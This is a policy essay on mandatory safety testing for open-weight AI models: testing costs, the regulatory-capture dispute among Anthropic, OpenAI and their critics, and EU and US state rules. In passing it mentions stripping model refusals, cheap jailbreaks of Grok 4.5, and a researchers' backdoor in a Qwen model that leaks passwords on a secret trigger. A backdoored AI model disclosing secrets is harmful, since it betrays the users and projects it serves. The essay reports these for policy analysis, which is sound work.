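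Events since August 2025 have weakened two of its claims. It said that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, but less than a year later Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network. It also described caution at OpenAI and Meta, but Chinese developers have still published models close to the frontier, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Supporters of testing reply that developers near the frontier can afford it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the computing threshold for the EU's strictest duties cost tens of millions of euros, and that only a handful of companies built such models. A $2 million test would add well under a tenth to the cost of a €30 million training run. Miles Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged the most demanding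 requirements "(mostly) feasible for big companies", though he had other complaints about the draft. AI Frontiers concedes that only a few well-funded firms may be able to develop frontier models if progress depends on ever more computing.

That reply works as long as dangerous models remain expensive to build. If a start-up can build one for $5 million, the test becomes a heavy burden on a company whose model needs testing. The model would be just as dangerous as one from a richer company, so the choice would be between subsidising the test and accepting the risk.

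### Who would pay

Universities and nonprofit laboratories such as EleutherAI mostly train models far smaller than the leading ones. Under a rule based on measured capability, they would normally pay only for the initial screening. A screening test like Cybench would cost very little, but one of five long agent benchmarks at $14,000 each would cost $70,000, enough to stop a doctoral student from publishing a model.

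Start-ups that train strong models from scratch would have to pay the full cost of testing with little revenue. The 48% in the first calculation is most realistic for them. A large company such as Alibaba or Nvidia could easily pay the same amount.

Downstream modifiers are by far the largest group. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of models from the French company Mistral, according to AI Frontiers. Testing each one at $1,000 would have cost $338 million. Many modifiers spend very little on the change itself. The hostile retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used two chips for 17 hours, or about $68 of chip time at $2 per chip-hour. A rule requiring full testing of every modified version would end most of this work or, more likely, be ignored.

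Companies that only run open models also bear some of the cost. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that these companies may have to supply safety controls that a closed model's provider would otherwise handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A hospital that downloads a free model may therefore pay for monitoring and testing that a subscription to a closed service would include.

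### Testing less capable models less

The simplest way to reduce the burden on small developers is to set lighter requirements for weaker models. DeepSeek adopted a version of this in a policy it published in December, according to Inc. Russia. If a model is weaker than the best open-weight models in a dangerous field, the company can publish it after routine checks. If it matches or beats them but trails the leading closed models, it needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If it equals the leading closed models in even one dangerous field, DeepSeek must show an adequate safety margin before publishing the weights. The policy has not yet kept any particular model closed.

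AI Frontiers argues that exemptions for cheaper models create a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier. If a model that completes four steps of a simulated attack needs a $200 test and one that completes five needs a $2 million test, a small developer has good reason to keep its model at four. A regulator could make testing costs rise more gradually by starting with benchmarks, then testing the model with its refusals removed, and requiring expensive retraining only when earlier results come close to the pass mark.

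Exempting small companies regardless of what their models can do would be a worse solution. A company with 20 employees can publish a strong model, or fine-tune someone else's to be better at hacking, and the company's size doesn't limit the harm attackers can do with it.

### Public money and shared tests

A government could also pay for the testing. RAND's review covered 37 open-weight model families released over 16 months. Testing all of them at $2 million each would have cost $74 million, or about $55 million a year, which a large government could afford. The American testing centre CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware.

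But the centre had no permanent legal standing, and its voluntary early-access agreements are with five large American companies. A small developer would need some assurance that its model would not be queued behind theirs. Public funding also doesn't compensate a developer for sales lost while it waits.

Shared test suites reduce the cost of writing tests, because one team can do the work for everybody. Nvidia and Microsoft's Model Risk Bench, which Nvidia put on GitHub in December 2026, combines tests, shared definitions of risk, and further training to fix the weaknesses the tests find. Other contributors include Cisco, Hugging Face and Scale AI, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has built the suite's list of risks into an index that compares open-weight and closed models. The index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model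 can't score well by refusing everything.

The list is more useful to a business choosing a model than to a regulator worried about catastrophe. It covers 30 types of risk under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. No heading is devoted to biological weapons. Developers can train on public test questions, which makes high scores less informative. A company that builds on somebody else's model can consult free results from Gray Swan, which lets anyone examine and cite the data from its public evaluations.

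Shared tests would reduce the $2 million bill only slightly. They could save much of the staff's time, but each developer would still have to retrain its own model, which accounts for half the total.

### Deadlines and modified versions

A fixed deadline for reviewers would help developers plan, provided the law specified what happens when the reviewer misses it. If models are then approved automatically, an overloaded agency will let some through unexamined, but if they are refused, the deadline doesn't help the developer. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the weights' publication, so 30 days can be enough for benchmarks and jailbreak tests. Retraining a model the size of Kimi K3 as part of the testing might take longer, and an agency working to a short deadline would be tempted to skip that test.

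A regulator could rely on the original developer's results for modified versions of a model if the original test was demanding enough. If a developer spends $1 million trying to make its model dangerous in biology and the result stays well below the limit, a company that spends $5,000 teaching the model to summarise insurance claims is very unlikely to push it over. One worst-case test could therefore spare thousands of companies that modify the model from running their own.

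Results for safeguards and behaviour transfer less well. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks, Help Net Security reports. Anyone modifying a model must also be sure that they started from the one that was tested. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model, which then disclosed a project's passwords and keys when given a secret trigger. The original developer can guard against swapped files with a cryptographic signature, which lets users check that their copy matches the published one.

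A signature does not cover changes made afterwards. Someone who fine-tunes the model for customer service would still need to rerun the cheap behaviour tests. Training it on virology papers, or merging it with another strong model, may take it beyond anything the original developer tested, so whoever does this should run a new capability test in the relevant field.

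## Whether common testing favours closed laboratories

A testing rule can set the same requirements for every developer and still help some of them take customers from others. Critics of mandatory testing call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules come to benefit the firms they govern, for instance by keeping out competitors. They mostly mean Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models and have both asked the American government to require safety testing.

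In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he thought was harming start-ups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, quotes Sacks as saying on a podcast in March 2026 that Anthropic's plans would require companies to get Washington's permission to release new models.

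Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to that, so Sacks had described the policy fairly well. That does not establish whether the policy would shut out competitors, or whether Anthropic wants it to.

### What the two companies asked for in June

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which the American aviation regulator must certify before they carry passengers. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, though the essay never mentions open-weight models. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

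The more detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay doesn't mention them either. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spent $200 million on an extremely capable model and gave the weights away would be exempt, because it would meet neither financial condition. This exemption benefits small open developers, but it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement the following month that all sufficiently capable models should face testing. Anthropic does say that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

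OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes less demanding rules than Anthropic's framework, which came out eight days later. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI would require companies to secure "unreleased" weights, which does not rule out publishing them.

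### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The argument about open weights became much more intense in July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and reports suggested that some American officials wanted to stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July, according to the copy on Nvidia's website. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face, IBM, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

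The signatories first argue on economic grounds that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that a customer holding the weights can't become locked into one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared data and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

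PPC Land counted 77 signatory organisations by 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Microsoft put the total above 270 a day later. Google and OpenAI at first abstained but signed over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign.

Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or other limits on open weights. But the letter does not reject testing. The signatories list evaluation and red teaming among the things openness makes possible, and they don't say whether a compulsory test would count as a premature restriction. OpenAI evidently thinks it would not, since it called for compulsory evaluations less than two months before signing.

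Amodei replied on 27 July in the statement for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Besides testing, he asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

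He also wrote that recent industry proposals, none of which he named, would test the most capable models regardless of their country of origin or whether their weights were public, while exempting weaker models from start-ups and universities. OpenAI's position in September resembles that description. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asks Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability and aimed at "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. He adds that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He does not explain how a tester should treat a model whose safeguards anyone can remove, the issue on which a capability-based rule would most help or hurt open developers.

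Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to agree. His critics can argue that if only the United States required tests, American open-weight developers would face them and China's Moonshot would not. After Kimi K3 appeared, Sacks warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But this gap also weakens the charge of regulatory capture, because a purely American test would not stop Anthropic's customers from downloading Kimi K3. To shut out that competitor, the government would also have to restrict the use of foreign models, and Amodei opposes such a ban.

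### Rules written for a hosted service

Closed developers would gain most from a common rule if passing relied on controls that only they have. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act when a developer's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even after counting active safeguards. A closed developer would get credit for its filters, monitoring and account bans, while an open-weight developer would get almost no credit for such safeguards.

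Where those controls work, the closed developer deserves credit for them, because its release is less dangerous. The rule becomes unfair if it gives credit for controls that don't work, or requires controls for a model that doesn't need them. Suppose a law required every large developer to be able to suspend a user within an hour. A company that published the weights of a model with no dangerous skills would break the law, while a company selling a dangerous model with an easily fooled monitoring system would comply.

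A regulator could avoid both mistakes by basing the limit on what a hostile user can do with the version available to them. Monitoring would then count only to the extent that testers had failed to get round it. Grok 4.5 would earn little credit for its refusals, because FAR.AI got past them cheaply. An open-weight developer could pass by keeping its model's dangerous skills low, in areas where the methods for doing so are effective.

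Smaller details can also unintentionally favour hosted models. Anthropic wants developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, including any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights. For a closed model, this means a break-in, but for an open-weight model whose licence forbids harmful changes, it could include every copy that a stranger has stripped of its refusals in order to misuse it. Lawmakers could limit this duty to unpublished weights, as OpenAI does with its security requirement.

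Government purchasing rules could also favour closed laboratories. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and that evaluators judge each system as deployed "rather than the underlying model in isolation". One evaluation of a closed service could then cover every agency that subscribes to it, while ten agencies that run the same open-weight model with different filters may need ten evaluations. The government could reduce the closed service's advantage by evaluating the weights once and giving agencies standard filters and monitoring tools. Each agency would then only have to show that it had installed them correctly.

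### Who writes the standards

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal law, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests giving the industry a formal role through a "frontier AI regulatory organization". This could follow existing models such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

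Companies that build frontier models know a great deal about testing them, so they should help write the standards. But they may, without any bad intent, write standards that suit their own way of working. Engineers who have spent years running a hosted service will naturally ask how quickly a developer can detect misuse, but may not think to ask how much retraining a downloaded model's safeguards can withstand.

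The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's blueprint describes its plan to override state laws much more fully than its measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. Those unfinished parts would largely determine whether a capable open-weight model could pass, and the institute expects policymakers to do much of the work of finishing them. ARI proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework. Public officials would then make the final decision, but this would protect open-weight developers only if the officials also consulted people who publish and modify models, including some from outside the largest companies.

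The standards would also have to be public. In August 2026 the White House planned to keep its testing framework private and share the details only with selected companies, according to Forlini (2026). That would give those companies an advantage over all other developers. It would most harm open-weight developers, who need to know the pass mark before the main training run. The government could publish the methods and pass marks but keep the test questions secret, so that developers could not train on the answers.

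### Responsibility for what strangers do

A testing law may also affect who pays when a model causes harm. Anthropic argues that obeying the federal rules should give a developer no immunity under other laws, and OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harms. Either approach would apply equally to open and closed developers but would worry open-weight developers more, because they cannot ban someone who misuses a model or recall copies of it.

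A model might score 30 on a biology test with a limit of 40, even after the developer has tried hard to make it more dangerous. Six months later, someone trains it on a private collection of virology data, raises its score to 55 and uses it in an attack. If courts could hold the original developer responsible without limit, few companies would publish a capable model, and their insurers might not let them. The law could instead hold the original developer responsible for misuse that a competent test would have revealed before release, and hold whoever modified the model responsible for the dangerous abilities they added.

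That would remove much of the disadvantage, but it would also weaken the developer's reason to do more than the test requires. Lawmakers could withhold the protection from developers that hid results or knew that the official test missed a danger. They would also have to decide who besides the developer has duties. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 place obligations only on model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws. But a company that hosts an open-weight model for thousands of customers may be the only one able to watch for misuse.

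### Familiarity with the testers

A company that works with the testing agency every month learns what the testers look for, which results worry them and how to present evidence. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI unreleased models to test, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). A university or small company submitting its first model may have none of that experience.

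People also move between agencies and companies. OpenAI recommends that experienced AI researchers serve temporary "tours of duty" at CAISI. The agency needs their skills, and most people with recent frontier experience work for a few large companies. But a tester who expects to return to one of those companies may hesitate to fail its model, or may find its methods more familiar than a competitor's.

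Anthropic's framework proposes some useful protections for private evaluators. The evaluators would disclose their financial interests, might have to wait before taking certain jobs, and could draw their funding from a common pool instead of the company they were judging. The government could rate them and assign them to developers at random, so that a company could not choose the most lenient. An agency could apply the same rules to its own staff. It could also publish its waiting list and give every developer the same advance guidance, which would help a newcomer more than any rule about conflicts of interest.

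### What an exemption does to competition

Exempting open-weight models would remove all these disadvantages but put closed laboratories at a disadvantage instead. The federal review planned in August 2026 would reportedly have covered only closed models. TechCentral.ie wrote that the exemption was probably meant to help the United States compete with China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have had to prepare models for testing and wait for the results, while companies that published their weights would not.

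Exempting open-weight models from testing is a poor way to protect small firms. TechCentral.ie lists Meta and Nvidia among the developers of open models, and both could afford any test described so far. A start-up with a closed model would have to go through testing, while Meta could skip it by publishing its model's weights. An exemption for models below a capability threshold would help small developers of both kinds.

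An exemption for open-weight models may also give developers a reason to publish the weights. Suppose a company expects to earn $4 million more by keeping a model closed than by publishing it, before counting the effects of testing. If testing costs $2 million and the delay costs $3 million in lost sales, and publishing avoids both, the company makes $1 million more by publishing. If the advantage of staying closed were $10 million instead of $4 million, the company would keep the weights private and pay for the test.

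The largest closed laboratories would be very unlikely to change their business for savings of that size. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual pace of $65 billion, or more than $5 billion a month. The exemption would matter more to companies that earn their money from other sources, such as advertising or chips, and can give a model away at little cost.

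Exempting open-weight models from testing would give companies a much stronger incentive to publish weights if a failed test could block a release. A company whose model was about to fail could lose all the revenue it expected from the closed service, and publishing the weights would be its only legal way to get the model to users. The exemption would be most valuable to the developers of the most dangerous models, and it would encourage them to choose the one form of release that nobody can reverse. A voluntary review that can't block a release creates little of this pressure, so an exemption that does limited harm now could become dangerous if Congress made the tests binding.

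### Who profits from which rule

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes its money helps predict its position on open weights. The table covers companies named in that article or on the list of signatories.

| Group | Main source of income from AI | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Selling access to mostly closed models | Higher prices if rules keep strong open-weight models off the market |
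| Nvidia | Selling chips | More developers and users who need chips |
| Cloud and hosting firms, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Together AI | Renting out computers that run models | More models to host, without depending on one supplier |
| Investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Stakes in start-ups | Cheaper models for those start-ups to build on, and fewer rules for any that train their own |
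| Businesses that use AI | Their own products and services | Lower prices and more choice |

Some of these interests are mixed. Google and Microsoft each appear in one row, but both develop models and rent out computers. Axios points out that widely available open models could force OpenAI and Anthropic to lower their prices as they prepare to go public. But restricting open models could make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which might hurt both companies.

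Three days after signing the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founders include SpaceXAI and more than 25 other companies, to seek regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Sacks also has interests of his own. Gizmodo, in an article hostile to him, reports that he and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings, but that people still question his position.

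None of this settles who is right. Anthropic might profit from a rule that is also necessary, just as a company that makes smoke alarms profits from a sound fire code. Amodei's claim that nobody can withdraw published weights is true whoever makes it. Nvidia and Meta, whose interests are opposed to Anthropic's, signed a letter making much the same point, which gives outsiders good reason to believe it.

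A company's interests matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. If Anthropic reports that an unreleased model is alarmingly good at biology, or Nvidia reports that open models have strengthened its customers' defences, a regulator should ask to see the evidence before relying on the claim. Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more trust, but only if the company gives something up by making them. OpenAI gave up very little by signing a letter in favour of open weights, because the letter left OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing intact.

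### What would show capture

One sign of regulatory capture would be a requirement that burdens open-weight developers without reducing any danger, such as the one-hour suspension rule applied to a harmless model. Another would be closed companies repeatedly lobbying for duties that mainly affect their competitors and against those that mainly affect themselves.

Anthropic's record on the second sign is mixed but mostly counts against the charge. According to Kahn, Amodei says the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The thresholds Anthropic has proposed support his claim. It earlier suggested covering companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion. The June framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million, which would exempt more companies. Anthropic also wants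 penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, which would fall heavily on Anthropic itself.

However, exempting small companies only partly answers the charge. The competitors most able to take Anthropic's customers include Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba, which are large enough for the thresholds to cover them if they also meet the computing condition and American law applies to them. A rule that exempts every start-up could still keep strong open-weight models off the market.

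OpenAI's support for regulation has drawn the same suspicion. Fortune (2026) reports one expert's view that OpenAI may support California's SB 53 partly to hinder competitors, though it quotes no admission of this motive. However, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision. Disagreement over such important terms makes a joint plan to exclude competitors less likely, though each company could still be seeking the version that suits it best.

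Better evidence would come from what happens to the market after a rule takes effect. Kahn argues by analogy that safety rules need not destroy competition, because San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. But he accepts that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. And a market with a handful of frontier developers could lose most of its competition if two or three dropped out.

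Research on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, offers a closer comparison. The law took effect in May 2018 and imposed new duties on companies that handle personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside suppliers for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after enforcement began, that use had fallen by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and a measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, although they persisted among advertising suppliers.

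The study shows that a common rule can favour large companies, at least for a time. It does not isolate the effect of a fixed cost, because the small suppliers lost business when websites stopped using them, which may have had nothing to do with whether they could afford to comply. Something similar could happen with AI if hospitals and banks chose well-known closed models because they were unsure whether an open-weight one met the rules. Unlike a subsidy for testing, a public register of test results would help with that problem.

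The size of the GDPR's effect is probably a poor guide to the size of any effect from common testing. The GDPR reached very small firms, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI would exempt most of them. Websites could also drop a supplier in a few minutes, but a company that has built its products on one model may need months to switch. The GDPR did not require products to pass a test before release, so the study provides little evidence about a rule that could block an open-weight release altogether.

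Researchers could still use the GDPR study's method to examine a testing law. They could record each open-weight and closed model's market share before the law took effect, then follow those shares for at least a year, since the first jump in concentration after the GDPR mostly disappeared. They could also compare developers just above the law's threshold with those just below it. If open-weight developers above the threshold lost customers or stopped publishing, researchers would need to check the test results too. Losing models that testers had shown to be dangerous would mean the law was working as intended. If most of the lost models had no dangerous skills, and their developers had given up because of paperwork, delays or duties that only a hosted service could meet, the charge of regulatory capture would be much harder to dismiss.

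## How laws in Europe and the American states treat open models

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier models, and these laws apply whether or not a developer publishes the weights. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source developers from paperwork, but not from safety testing. The threshold at which a law applies matters more to open-weight developers than any clause about openness, because California and New York set their thresholds so high that even the strongest open-weight models probably fall below them.

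### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Where it appears | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | The White House plan of August 2026, which left out open-weight models | Closed models | Dangerous models whose developers publish the weights |
| Training compute | EU (10^25 calculations), California and New York (10^26) | Very large models, even before training ends | Smaller or efficiently trained models with dangerous skills |
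| Measured capability | EU, as a second route | Capable models of any size | Models that nobody has tested properly |
| Company revenue | California and New York, for the heavier duties ($500 million a year) | Large companies | Strong models from start-ups and nonprofits |

Training compute is popular with lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, but call it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

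OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows the weakness of these thresholds. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 10^15 calculations a second in the number format most common in training. Even at that speed, training would have used about 7.6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below both thresholds. Yet OpenAI's researchers reportedly concluded that publishing the model could add biological risk.

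Under a capability trigger, whether the rules cover gpt-oss would depend on what the model can do, but a developer learns whether its model is covered only after paying to train it. The EU therefore uses compute to identify most models early and capability to correct the mistakes.

### What the EU spares open-source developers

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 calculations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many calculations. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

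The rules cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Uploading the weights to a public site counts, even if the download is free, as long as the company does it in the course of business. The legal term for the responsible company is "provider". If Moonshot uploads a model to Hugging Face, the provider is Moonshot, not Hugging Face.

Every provider has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These two duties apply even to providers of free and open-source models, because published weights reveal little about the training data. Providers of other models must also keep technical documents for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

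This relief has a modest effect on safety. The technical documents would include the results of any evaluations, so the authorities see less of an open-source developer's testing. But the Act doesn't require anyone to test models below the level of systemic risk for catastrophic dangers, so closed developers face no stricter testing requirement than open ones there.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the relief anyway. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. According to the guidelines, a licence fails if it:

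- allows only research or non-commercial use;
- forbids people to pass the model on;
- requires an extra licence above a certain number of users;
- requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

Meta's Llama licences have not met the EU's definition of an open-source model, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a licence. Under the definition, developers must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but they can keep the training data private. The definition is therefore narrower than "open-weight" but looser than the usual meaning of open source.

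A developer can check the identity of people who download the model and still qualify, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But the check controls only the first download and cannot limit a risky model to trusted users, because the licence must let those users pass the weights on to anybody.

### When a model poses systemic risk

The relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page is blunt: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." From then on, open and closed developers have the same duties. The procedure runs as follows:

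1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates the total computing it will use. Above 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced.
2. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross that line, even if training has not finished.
3. It may argue that the model is not among the most advanced after all, using benchmark results or forecasts. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.
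4. If the classification stands, it must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks on its safeguards. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This could cover a model like gpt-oss-120b, but only after someone noticed what it could do. If the model is already downloadable by then, designation can't undo the release.

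A developer can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the guidelines treat safeguards as part of the work the Act requires. This supports equal treatment, because a closed developer could otherwise use its filters and account bans to avoid evaluation, while an open-weight developer with the same model could not.

The guidelines work less well for older models. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so a developer might successfully argue that its model no longer qualifies, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

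Updates can also bring an open model under the full duties after its weights are public. The Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as work on the same model, and the developer has to keep a running total of the calculations used. Suppose a company publishes the weights at 9 × 10^24 calculations and then spends another 2 × 10^24 on an improved version. The full duties begin with the update, but other people already have the earlier version, which may be nearly as capable.

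### Removable safeguards in the Code of Practice

The Act does not describe how to test a model whose safeguards users can remove. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, gives more detail. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, and a company that uses another method must show that it is adequate. Anthropic has signed the Code, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, and Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Mistral committed to it too.

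The Code treats guardrail removal and the way a company releases its model as sources of risk to assess. It calls for safeguards that are robust under attack, including fine-tuning and jailbreaking, and whether they are adequate depends on how the company will release the model. Testers should also try to draw out as much dangerous ability as a realistic attacker could. For an open-weight model, that amounts to worst-case fine-tuning. The Code sets no budget for this, so one company could spend $20,000 and another $1 million, and both could claim to have imitated a realistic attacker.

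The Code also largely lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own limit, explains why, and should release a model only if it stays within that limit. Open and closed developers therefore face the same trigger and much the same tests, but two companies with equally dangerous models may apply different limits.

The Code makes its largest concession to open-weight models on monitoring after release. Özcan and colleagues report that it acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of a downloaded model, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. This is realistic, but warning those companies doesn't restrain a criminal who has the same weights, so the concession is safe only if the tests before release were demanding.

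### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who changes another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission says the change must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the person making the change can't find out or estimate the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.

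Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model uses close to one third of the original training compute. The hostile retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, against 550 billion in the original training. For a model of fixed size, compute grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the retraining used about 0.05% of the original compute and would have had to be some 600 times larger to reach one third. Removing a model's refusals can take only minutes, and merging two models may require almost no training.

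The rule therefore protects the thousands of people who adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it misses nearly everyone who makes a model more dangerous. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and says it is mainly meant for the future. Because the figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as a new model.

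The reasoning behind the rule puts more responsibility on the original developer. The Commission thinks that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold would change the risk. This implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals and training in virology that uses little compute, and should account for them in its own assessment.

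Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to exceed the threshold takes on the full duties, including notification. Fine-tuning through a closed service may be treated differently, because the Commission suggests that control of the weights may help decide who made the modification. The company that runs the service could therefore remain responsible for its customers' modifications.

### Mistral Large 4 under the European rules

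Mistral released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, after the Commission's power to impose fines took effect. It opened a preview on 6 October 2026 through its own service, where it monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that cybersecurity specialists and government authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions. Mistral published the weights on 29 October.

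Mistral Large 4 is clearly a general-purpose model, but it probably does not count as open source under the guidelines. Anyone may download it, train it further and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes a nearly identical condition. Mistral released the previous model, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without this condition. If the Commission reads the new licence as its guidelines suggest, Mistral must provide the full documentation even if the model poses no systemic risk.

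Whether the model does pose systemic risk depends first on its training compute, which can be estimated from the hardware. Mistral said it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială* puts the training time at two months, or about 5.2 million seconds. Assume that each chip can do 2.5 × 10^15 calculations a second and that training achieved 30% of that speed:

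3,800 × 5.2 million × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25

That is above the EU's threshold, but not by much. If the chips achieved less than about 20% of their top speed, the total would fall below 10^25. But Mistral was still training the model when it opened the preview, so the published version used more computing than the preview.

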